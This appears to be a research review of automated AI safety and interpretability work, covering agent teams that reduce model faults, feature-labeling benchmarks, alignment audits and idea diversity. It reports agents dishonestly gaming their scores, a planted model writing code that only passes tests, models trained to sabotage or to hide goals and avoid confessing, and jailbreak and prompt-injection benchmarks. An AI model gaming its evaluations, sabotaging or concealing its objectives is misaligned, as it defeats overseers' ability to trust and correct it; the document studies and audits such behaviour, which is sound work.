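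Scoring a team on several tests turned out to be essential, because a team scored on only one can improve greatly on it and barely at all on others. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two related benchmarks, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

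The score also leaves out a side effect of the improvements. Instruction-following got worse for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples are so small that it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In the latest version of the paper, the researchers added "largely" to their claim that the methods preserve general capability. They also removed "Reliably" from the title and limited its claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

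Some agents tried to raise their scores dishonestly. A monitor that read the agents' full records after each run found such attempts behind 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Gaming affected the research more in the April study. The agents found so many ways around the math and code tasks that Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the search. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for several hundred hours of work, which would have left the agents with little feedback.

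### Agents against 28 human researchers

To see how people would do on the same tests, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to search the literature and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained three models for each.

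The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. A team of agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead (95% interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours). On three faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average to get ahead.

Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one idea from a person paid $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run would cost $960 at the same rate. These figures exclude chip time, and a search through 150 methods uses far more of it than testing one proposal.

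A more serious problem with this comparison than cost is that the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. Under a geometric mean, an idea that works well on two tests and does nothing on a third scores zero. An agent that gets a zero can see which test caused it and fix the method half an hour later. On deception, the best human idea and the best automated method share a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Anthropic reports that the automated version performed 20% better. Since the two differ mainly in their refinements, a person who could see the scores might have closed much of that gap.

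The agents also tried about 150 methods per fault, against one to seven human ideas, which inflates their best score. If every human and automated idea were an independent draw from the same pool, the agents would still have won all seven contests about three times in four, given the numbers of ideas in the table. The result is therefore weak evidence that a typical automated idea is better than a typical human one, but much stronger evidence that agents can produce and test enough ideas to find a good one within a day. Chen and colleagues interpret it in roughly this way, and suggest that people should build the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine them. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

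### Whether human ideas help the agents

Chen and colleagues compared 30 fresh runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The agents given an idea were told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores. If people still had better judgment than the agents about where to look, the runs given human ideas should have scored higher.

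This suggests that a few hours of an experienced person's thinking add little to published research, at least for faults that many people have studied. Human ideas may still be useful to the agents, because both groups had read a survey of human research before they started.

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of five-agent teams in a test on jailbreaks, with seven teams of each kind. Each agent received a different human idea in the first kind, all five shared one idea in the second, and the third had no human ideas. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the final scores were statistically indistinguishable. Giving agents different ideas did make the early search broader, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (equivalent to about 3.7 equally used families of methods), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families) for a shared idea. This difference had disappeared after about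 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all the teams were down to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families out of a possible eight.

This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting points helped a lot. One possible reason is that the directions in April kept the agents apart for the whole run, while the human ideas in August kept them apart only briefly. The August agents also shared a literature survey that pointed them toward established methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one response over another. Where good methods are already in the literature, agents may lose little by converging on them. The August result is also based on seven teams of each kind, while the April result is based on one.

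Forcing the agents to be more original had mixed effects. In two runs, the agents tried to raise a score while a judge rejected any method it considered too predictable. On sycophancy, the winning score was higher than without the judge, but the model did worse in the audit and was only slightly better than the untrained one. On power seeking, the score was about the same, but the model was far safer in the audit.

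### What the agents could not do without

A restriction on methods can matter more than the amount of search. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy project with different limits on what the agents could change:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Imitation of example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
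| Any data, plus training the model to match its own undistorted answers | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The agents in the top row tried more methods than any other group and still finished last. They had good control over the data, but this could not make up for the missing training objective. In recombination theory, this amounts to testing more combinations without an essential component. When the agents received that objective, they adopted it immediately, and 84% of their acceptable methods used it. The study covers one fault and one run per row, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may well be noise.

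The researchers also removed parts of the agents' working environment, again on sycophancy, and compared the results after 150 methods. The full system closed 23.3% of the gap. It closed 17.1% without the forum where agents share results, 20.7% with neither internet access nor a literature survey, and 29.4% with a stored survey but no internet. Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs under the same conditions vary by more than these differences, so the experiment cannot reliably rank the parts. The rise of about six points with a stored survey and no internet, as large as the forum's apparent contribution, is therefore not good evidence that disconnecting the agents improves their work.

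Larger training sets did not help much either. For seven of the ten faults, the amount of data a method used had almost no relation to its score. Methods grew more complicated over time for every fault, but the more complicated methods did not score consistently better than simpler ones from the same stage of a run.

### Where the gains flatten

Averaged over the ten faults, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The average gain per attempt was about twelve times smaller over the remaining three quarters. Chance alone would produce a similar curve. If scores were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the expected best of the first 37 ideas would be 75% of the expected best of 150. The averaged curve therefore cannot show how much the agents learned from earlier attempts.

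On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to beat a human idea that closed 10% of the gap, but they eventually closed 67%. Partway through, they switched from imitating good answers to preference optimization. Stopping the run after half a day would have made the problem look nearly intractable.

The audits suggest that useful returns may flatten sooner than the scores do. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ranked the acceptable methods by score and audited four from each list. Lower audit scores are safer:

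| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. If this pattern is general, much of the later search raises the benchmark score without making the model noticeably safer. Chen and colleagues had only four methods for each of the two faults, so they cannot tell whether the gains stop or become too small to detect, and they present the finding as an open question.

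Their longest experiments lasted a week. Twelve agents, each with eight data-center chips, tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The score, out of 100, combines how many of the ten behaviors improved with how much they improved:

| Time | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
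|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The agents working on the smaller model reached half of their final score in the first two hours. They gained only 1.1 points between the first day and the third, but another 3.4 points over the next four days, so the apparent plateau on day three was temporary.

The larger model reached its best score about halfway through its 227 scored submissions, with 80 hours left, and none of the last 112 submissions beat it. If the submissions had been independent draws from an unchanging pool, the best one would have fallen in the first half of the run 50% of the time. The 80 hours without improvement therefore don't rule out further gains from a longer search, though those gains would probably come slowly.

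In both runs, the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests more often than the original did, and this rule held the score down more than any lack of effective methods. One rejected version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two failed the same check. On the larger model, rejected submissions reached 54.4, though the top four had also lost some arithmetic ability. The agents could easily find ways to make a model safer by making it less helpful, but ways to make it safer without making it worse in other respects became scarce, so the curve flattened.

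These experiments can't show what happens over months. Runs on individual faults ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving, so each run either looks flat at the end or has no data past 48 hours. The tests, the literature and the agents' underlying model also stayed almost the same, while a longer program of research could change all of them. And because each test was quick, the agents could make hundreds of attempts. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each test slow and allow far fewer attempts.

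### Working directly on a frontier model

In the last experiment, a weaker model tried to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, a restriction meant to keep the experiments short. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit covering the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

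The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Published alignment methods for other models have used 300,000 or more, but those had to cover much more than ten faults. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit, and the agent was trying to improve that score, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement persists after further large-scale training on other tasks, which a company would normally want to do before release.

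The result is still more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, in which the researchers took a method from a small model and hoped it would work on a large one. This time the agent searched on the large model itself, so it could drop anything that did not work there. Wen and colleagues had already suggested that ideas from small models might be worse than ideas agents would find directly on large ones. Searching directly takes more resources per attempt. The agent made about 50 attempts in 60 hours, while the August teams typically made about 150 in 48 hours or less.

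## What automated interpretability research gains from more search

An agent that lowers a sycophancy score succeeds even if nobody knows why its method works. In interpretability, the goal is an explanation, which is harder to score. More effort can go toward labeling more of a model's internal parts, searching longer for the part that matters, or running more investigations of the same model, and the returns to these differ.

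### Neurons, features and circuits

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Many neurons, the individual units of the network, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This complicates the obvious way to study a model, which is to find out what each neuron responds to. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

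A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of features, z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features. In a common version, training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + c · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and c sets the penalty for using many features at once. Under this pressure, many features come to match something a person can recognize, such as a language, a grammatical structure or a topic. The full set of features is called a dictionary. The formula rewards a short, accurate description of the activations. It has no term for whether a feature means anything, or whether the model relies on it to produce an answer.

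A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. Most are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position.

Labeling features seems ideal for automation because there are so many of them and each label is a short, repetitive job. In 2023 OpenAI had a language model describe neurons after reading the texts that activated them most. A year later the vision agent MAIA also ran experiments, generating and editing images to see which changes a neuron responded to. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in 2024 that labeling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature. It would cost $8,500 with a stronger commercial model and about $200,000 with earlier methods. At one minute per feature,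 a person would need about 12 years of full-time work.

At those prices, returns to labeling barely diminish, because the millionth label costs no more than the first. But these labels are based on a quick look at the texts that activate a feature, and many are too broad.

### Testing and refining labels

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that treats a feature's label as a hypothesis. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures whether each one does, and revises the label where the predictions fail. In one case the original label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

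For each feature, the researchers used seven measures to rank the original label against the labels from up to four rounds of refinement. A refined label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These results are weak evidence that refinement helps, because one of the four refined labels would come first 80% of the time if all five labels were independent and equally good. That comparison is rough, since successive versions of a label resemble one another. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than the label from any single round of refinement.

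Extra rounds seem to add little with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the better-tested of the two stronger models. The first round won more often than the fourth on both layers the researchers tested. If each round improved the label, the last would win most often. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also conclude that most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds.

The same system can search for features. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the agent compares activations on Spanish texts with activations on other texts. This produces many candidates, which a language model then screens, keeping only 0.2% to 4%. The features it kept responded more strongly to their intended category than to random text for all five language families tested, and for code, math and harmful content.

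That is still a correlation, since a feature may be active whenever a model reads Spanish and have no influence on what the model writes. Researchers can test for influence by changing the feature's activity and watching the output, which they call steering. In one demonstration, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suppressed a feature linked to explosives. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request about explosives, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This is much better evidence than a label, though it covers only a handful of prompts.

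### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find features that match a concept and features that influence the model. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing, and must pick the feature that best represents it from a dictionary of 131,072. The dictionary comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open models. The agent writes short texts, called probes, and a tool reports either the features that respond most strongly or the responses of features the agent chooses. The agent can run any number of probes within an hour, then submits one feature.

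The benchmark compares that feature with an "expert" reference, chosen in advance, on three scores. The rank score depends on how prominent the feature is when the model reads about the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average position when all 131,072 features are sorted by activation, and r_exp is the reference feature's average position. A feature as prominent as the reference scores 100.

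Selectivity measures whether the feature responds to the concept and to little else:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does. Some controls are deliberately confusing, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar.

The steering score measures influence on the model's replies:

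steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

A language model rates how strongly each reply expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. T_f is the average rating when the evaluator adds the feature to the model's activations, T_base is the average with no change, and T_random is the average after adding a random direction of the same size. The overall score is the mean of the three.

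Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times:

| Agent | Overall | Selectivity | Steering | Probe texts per attempt | Features tested per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 98.92 | 57.75 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 51 | 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62 | 52 |
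| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 83 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 115 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 51 | 23 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 33 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 88 | 22 |

The agents came close to the reference on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. In seven of the ten attempts in one Portuguese set, they submitted features that had no effect on the language of the replies. In the other three, the features they submitted usually made the model answer in Portuguese.

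Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The agents could measure activations but could not steer the model, so they had to guess which features would influence it. The reference also had an advantage because the benchmark's designers used the evaluation texts to check most of the expert features. Even so, some of the agents' features beat the reference on individual measures. For real estate listings, two of them had more than twice the reference's effect on the replies, although they also produced broken text a third to half of the time. On Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol's feature separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference. Its overall score was still only 64, compared with the reference's 95, because its average position was 643rd and the reference's was 13th.

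Agents that searched more did not consistently get better results. Kimi K3 came first with 39 probe texts per attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol came seventh with 115. Across the ten agents, overall score has a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the number of texts and about 0.2 with the number of features tested. With so few agents, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The agents also decided when to stop, so a long search may just mean that an agent was struggling. These figures therefore don't show whether a given agent would improve with a larger budget.

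The search records show that Claude Opus 5 came across the reference feature in 57 of its 60 attempts. It submitted the feature 25 times and tested it but chose a different one 27 times. Sonnet 5 came across the reference feature in 54 attempts, submitted it 24 times, and ignored it without a direct test 21 times. The agents usually found the right feature but lacked a reliable way to choose among candidates, so a wider search could have helped in only a few cases.

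The agents sometimes chose good experiments. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 found one with an activation of 33 on a sentence about a cat. It then tried the phrase "Copycat killer", got 44, and correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters c-a-t. In two other cases, the experiment was sound but the agent misread the result. While looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching passages in Portuguese and English, measured 3.8 on the Portuguese and 4.5 on the English, and submitted the feature anyway. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, measured an activation of 70 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms and dismissed it as negligible.

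Repeating the whole investigation is more promising. Tan and colleagues compared each agent's average steering score with the score it would get by keeping the best of its three attempts at every task. Grok 4.6 would rise from 31 to 46, more than half the distance to the reference, and the ten agents would gain about 10 points on average. Getting that gain requires running the steering test on every candidate, so the extra effort would go into checking as well as searching.

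### Explaining a circuit

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that starts after the search for a circuit is finished. An agent receives the circuit and must explain what each component does. The benchmark has 84 small models with 163 components. The researchers know the right answers because each model imitates a short program, such as one that counts how often the letter x has appeared so far.

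The agent observes each component's activity, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by interfering with the component. If the test contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then assigns each component one of five general roles and describes the task of the whole circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at assigning roles, with 79% right. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at describing the task, with 83%. Detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

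In a hand-checked sample, the three commercial models' hypotheses almost always followed from what they had observed, but their testing went wrong more often. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code ran successfully only 52% of the time. Claude's tests were more likely to miss part of the claim, though its code worked 93% of the time. Generating more hypotheses would not fix failing code or incomplete tests.

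An agent can also give a correct answer without testing it, and counting correct answers doesn't reveal this. The researchers gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the circuits and let it choose its own methods. It named the task correctly as often as the structured agent did. But in 12 of the 31 cases it had only observed the model, and in four it had worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

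The structured agent then tried to explain a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got seven wrong. It often concluded that a component helped cause the answer because the answer was visible in the component's activity, even when interfering with the component made little difference. This is only one circuit, but it shows that a ranking on small artificial models may be a poor predictor of performance on real ones.

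### Auditing a model for hidden behavior

An alignment audit is a broader investigation in which the auditor looks for unwanted goals or habits without knowing what they are, using interpretability tools, ordinary conversation or both. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of colleagues to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

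A few months later, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent working alone on the same challenge, under realistic conditions, found the goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and working longer on a wrong hypothesis helps little. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel from the same starting point and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

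Pooling agents produced one of the clearest gains from extra effort in automated interpretability, but the size of the gain depends on how many agents Anthropic pooled. Four independent agents with a 13% success rate would include at least one success 43% of the time. If the pool was much larger than four, the system lost some of the possible benefit, either because the agents made the same mistakes or because the pooling step did not always select the right answer. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same challenge it used for testing, so the results may overstate the agent's performance.

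A second agent, designed for breadth, held hundreds of conversations with test models and surfaced seven of ten planted behaviors. It produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read, so running this agent for longer creates more human work.

AuditBench replaced the single challenge with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training to keep it from confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigates with a fixed budget of text and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools:

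| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw-text prompts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
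| Summaries of automated Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools broaden the search by having a helper model write a varied batch of prompts, and the investigator agent reads all the results. Without the helper, the same techniques brought no improvement, partly because the agents underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text prompting, the agent never tried it.

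Other tools made the agents perform worse. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents used up their budget on false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this problem, in which a tool can reveal accurate evidence when tested separately but still fail to help an agent that has to notice the evidence, interpret it and follow it up.

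The gains also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models were easiest to audit when they had learned the behavior from documents describing it. They were hardest to audit when they had learned it from example conversations and then been trained with a penalty for confessing, and no tool raised the success rate on those models by more than 2.1 percentage points. This may help explain why Anthropic found interpretability tools essential in a 2025 challenge, while in AuditBench they trailed the best prompting tools. The 2025 challenge, which used one model, inspired AuditBench's document-based method. Interpretability tools gave an overall benefit on the AuditBench group that combined this method with the weaker training against confession.

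frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists auditing games among the tasks that people can safely hand to AI agents, because anyone can check the result. That is true only of the games. In a real audit nobody knows what the hidden behavior is, or whether there is one, so false alarms matter as well. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for both. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training to hide what they were doing, which makes this an easier test than AuditBench.

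### When the unit of analysis is wrong

Labeling every feature in a dictionary and refining the labels does not test whether the dictionary describes the model well. If the features are the wrong units, agents can spend any amount of effort labeling them and still explain very little about the model. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether sparse autoencoders have this problem.

Human researchers had already put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those the detector had trained on. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on a model's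 activations, did better and takes very little compute. After this and other work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found a similar result across many classification tasks. Features from sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers say they repeatedly found a promising result, looked hard for a stronger simple method to compare it with, and saw the advantage disappear. An automated researcher that compares its work with a weak alternative could keep reporting progress indefinitely.

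Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial activations from known features, and a sparse autoencoder recovered only 9% of those features. If real models are similar, most labels in an autoencoder's dictionary describe something other than the features the model uses.

Agents can also work on improving the method. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 running overnight on another artificial test, in which each experiment took about 20 minutes. The score was F1, which combines how often a feature activates when it should with how often its activations are correct. It rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. One of the most useful changes came from a 2010 paper the researcher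 had never heard of.

That is a fast return on a few days of computing, but nobody has shown that it carries over to real language models. The researcher's attempts to check this gave mixed results, and one version of the best idea appeared to break. Measures for real models are noisy, so a proper trial of one change can cost more than $1,000. The artificial test is also easier because its data satisfy the method's main assumption by construction. *SynthSAEBench*, the paper that introduced the test, therefore calls it a lower bound. A design that fails it is unlikely to work elsewhere, but one that passes may still fail on a real model. Claude could therefore bring the score close to its apparent limit without producing any evidence that the assumption holds in real models.

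Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that critics tested them on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that their value lies in finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so a researcher must already know what to detect. The objection to the classification studies is fair, and it also applies to SAEScientist-Bench, which gives the agent the concept in advance.

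Auditing is closer to the use they have in mind, and AuditBench offers a case in their favor. One model was subtly biased against laws regulating AI. In one version, the model had learned this bias from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The agent found that version's bias in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. With two of the prompting tools, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agents still asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior.

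## Whether automated researchers keep producing different ideas

Ten agents that all propose the same method learn little more than one would, so returns to effort depend on whether agents repeat themselves more as they produce more ideas. Most of the evidence on repetition comes from studies in which researchers ask language models for many research proposals and measure how similar the proposals are.

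### Why copies of one model repeat one another

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it is more likely to write down some ideas than others. Copies of a model share their weights, the numbers set during training that determine these probabilities, so every copy given the same prompt has the same chance of proposing a particular idea. If that chance is 30%, ten copies working separately will propose the idea three times on average, and there is an 85% chance that at least two of them will propose it.

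Human researchers have favorite ideas too, but theirs differ because each person has studied different things. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, cite work attributing repetition partly to the fact that samples from a model all draw on the same knowledge. In a pilot, they gave Claude Haiku short profiles of 24 AI researchers and asked it to suggest one research direction for each. Twenty researchers got a direction that no one else got. The other four formed two pairs with matching directions, and both pairs' directions concerned uncertainty in clinical image analysis.

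Training that makes a model more helpful and agreeable may narrow its ideas further. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals from several models and found that the more heavily trained models produced a narrower range of proposals, at about the same quality. The models also differ in many other ways, so training may not be the cause.

Shared reading and instructions add to the overlap. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave five agent systems, all running on one model, the same five papers about learning from networks. One paper used random walks and another used polynomials. Four of the five resulting proposals used polynomials, and their names included PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN.

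### Counting distinct ideas

Researchers usually measure similarity by using a model to convert each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of ideas, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

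Shannon entropy, which Anthropic used in both of its studies, requires sorting the ideas into families first. If pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and 2^H is the equivalent number of equally common families.

The Vendi score avoids the sorting. Researchers put the similarities between n ideas into a table with n rows and n columns, divide by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions of meaning. The score is

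Vendi = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

It is 1 if all the ideas are identical and n if they are all unrelated. The table below applies the three measures to sets of four ideas, where ideas with the same letter are identical and ideas with different letters are unrelated:

| Ideas | Average distance | Entropy (bits) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
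| A, A, B, B | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In these cases the Vendi score equals 2^H. The two measures differ when ideas are partly alike. Two ideas with a similarity of 0.5 have a Vendi score of 1.75, but someone sorting them into families must count them as either one or two.

Average distance is the least informative of the three measures for studying returns. It rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 when a large set of ideas is spread evenly over a hundred unrelated families instead of ten. It also hardly changes as a model produces more ideas from the same pool, so it doesn't show when the pool is running out.

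None of these measures assesses quality, and a list of random topics would score well on all of them. They seem to capture what people mean by diversity, though. Chen, Tong and colleagues had five doctoral students compare pairs of proposal sets for diversity, and the Vendi score agreed with the majority 87% of the time. The score also depends on the embedding model. One set of proposals scored 8.1 with OpenAI's embeddings and 5.8 with an open-source alternative, so scores are comparable only within a study that uses one method throughout.

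### AI ideas and published papers

Tang and Yang carried out the largest comparison with human research. They took groups of five related papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology. Five agent frameworks each read the titles and abstracts and proposed an idea. Four could also search a database, limited to papers available at the time. The frameworks, run with five language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas.

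| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated citation impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The gap in the first row is modest but consistent, appearing with every framework, with every model and in every field except mathematics. If any two ideas were either identical or unrelated, an average distance of 0.554 would correspond to about 2.2 equally common families of ideas, compared with 2.5 for the human papers. This conversion is crude, because papers in one area always have something in common, but it suggests a loss of breadth closer to a tenth than to a half.

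The second gap is larger, but the comparison is less fair. The human papers in that row each cite at least one of the five starting papers, but a paper can cite another just for its dataset and be about something else. The agents had instructions to build on all five, so they would probably have stayed closer to the starting papers even if they were as imaginative as the human researchers.

Checking whether agents cover next year's common topics is an odd test of exploration, since a researcher gets no credit for working on something nobody else has noticed. It measures how well the agents anticipate where a field is going, which is useful in a different way.

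The citation figures are weaker still. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang averaged those of the 20 most similar human papers. For human papers, they appear to have used the papers' own citations. Among human papers, the average for similar papers has a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's actual citations. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than all five frameworks' scores, which range from 0.411 to 0.427.

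Nobody carried out any of the 219,655 ideas, so the study cannot show whether the narrower set contained fewer good ones. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The only large commercial model, GPT-5.4, accounted for about 1% of the runs, all of them based on papers from 2022. Its ideas were the most alike of any model's, with an average distance of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, so its results are no evidence that stronger models produce more varied ideas. However, it was the only model whose ideas had an estimated impact equal to that of human work.

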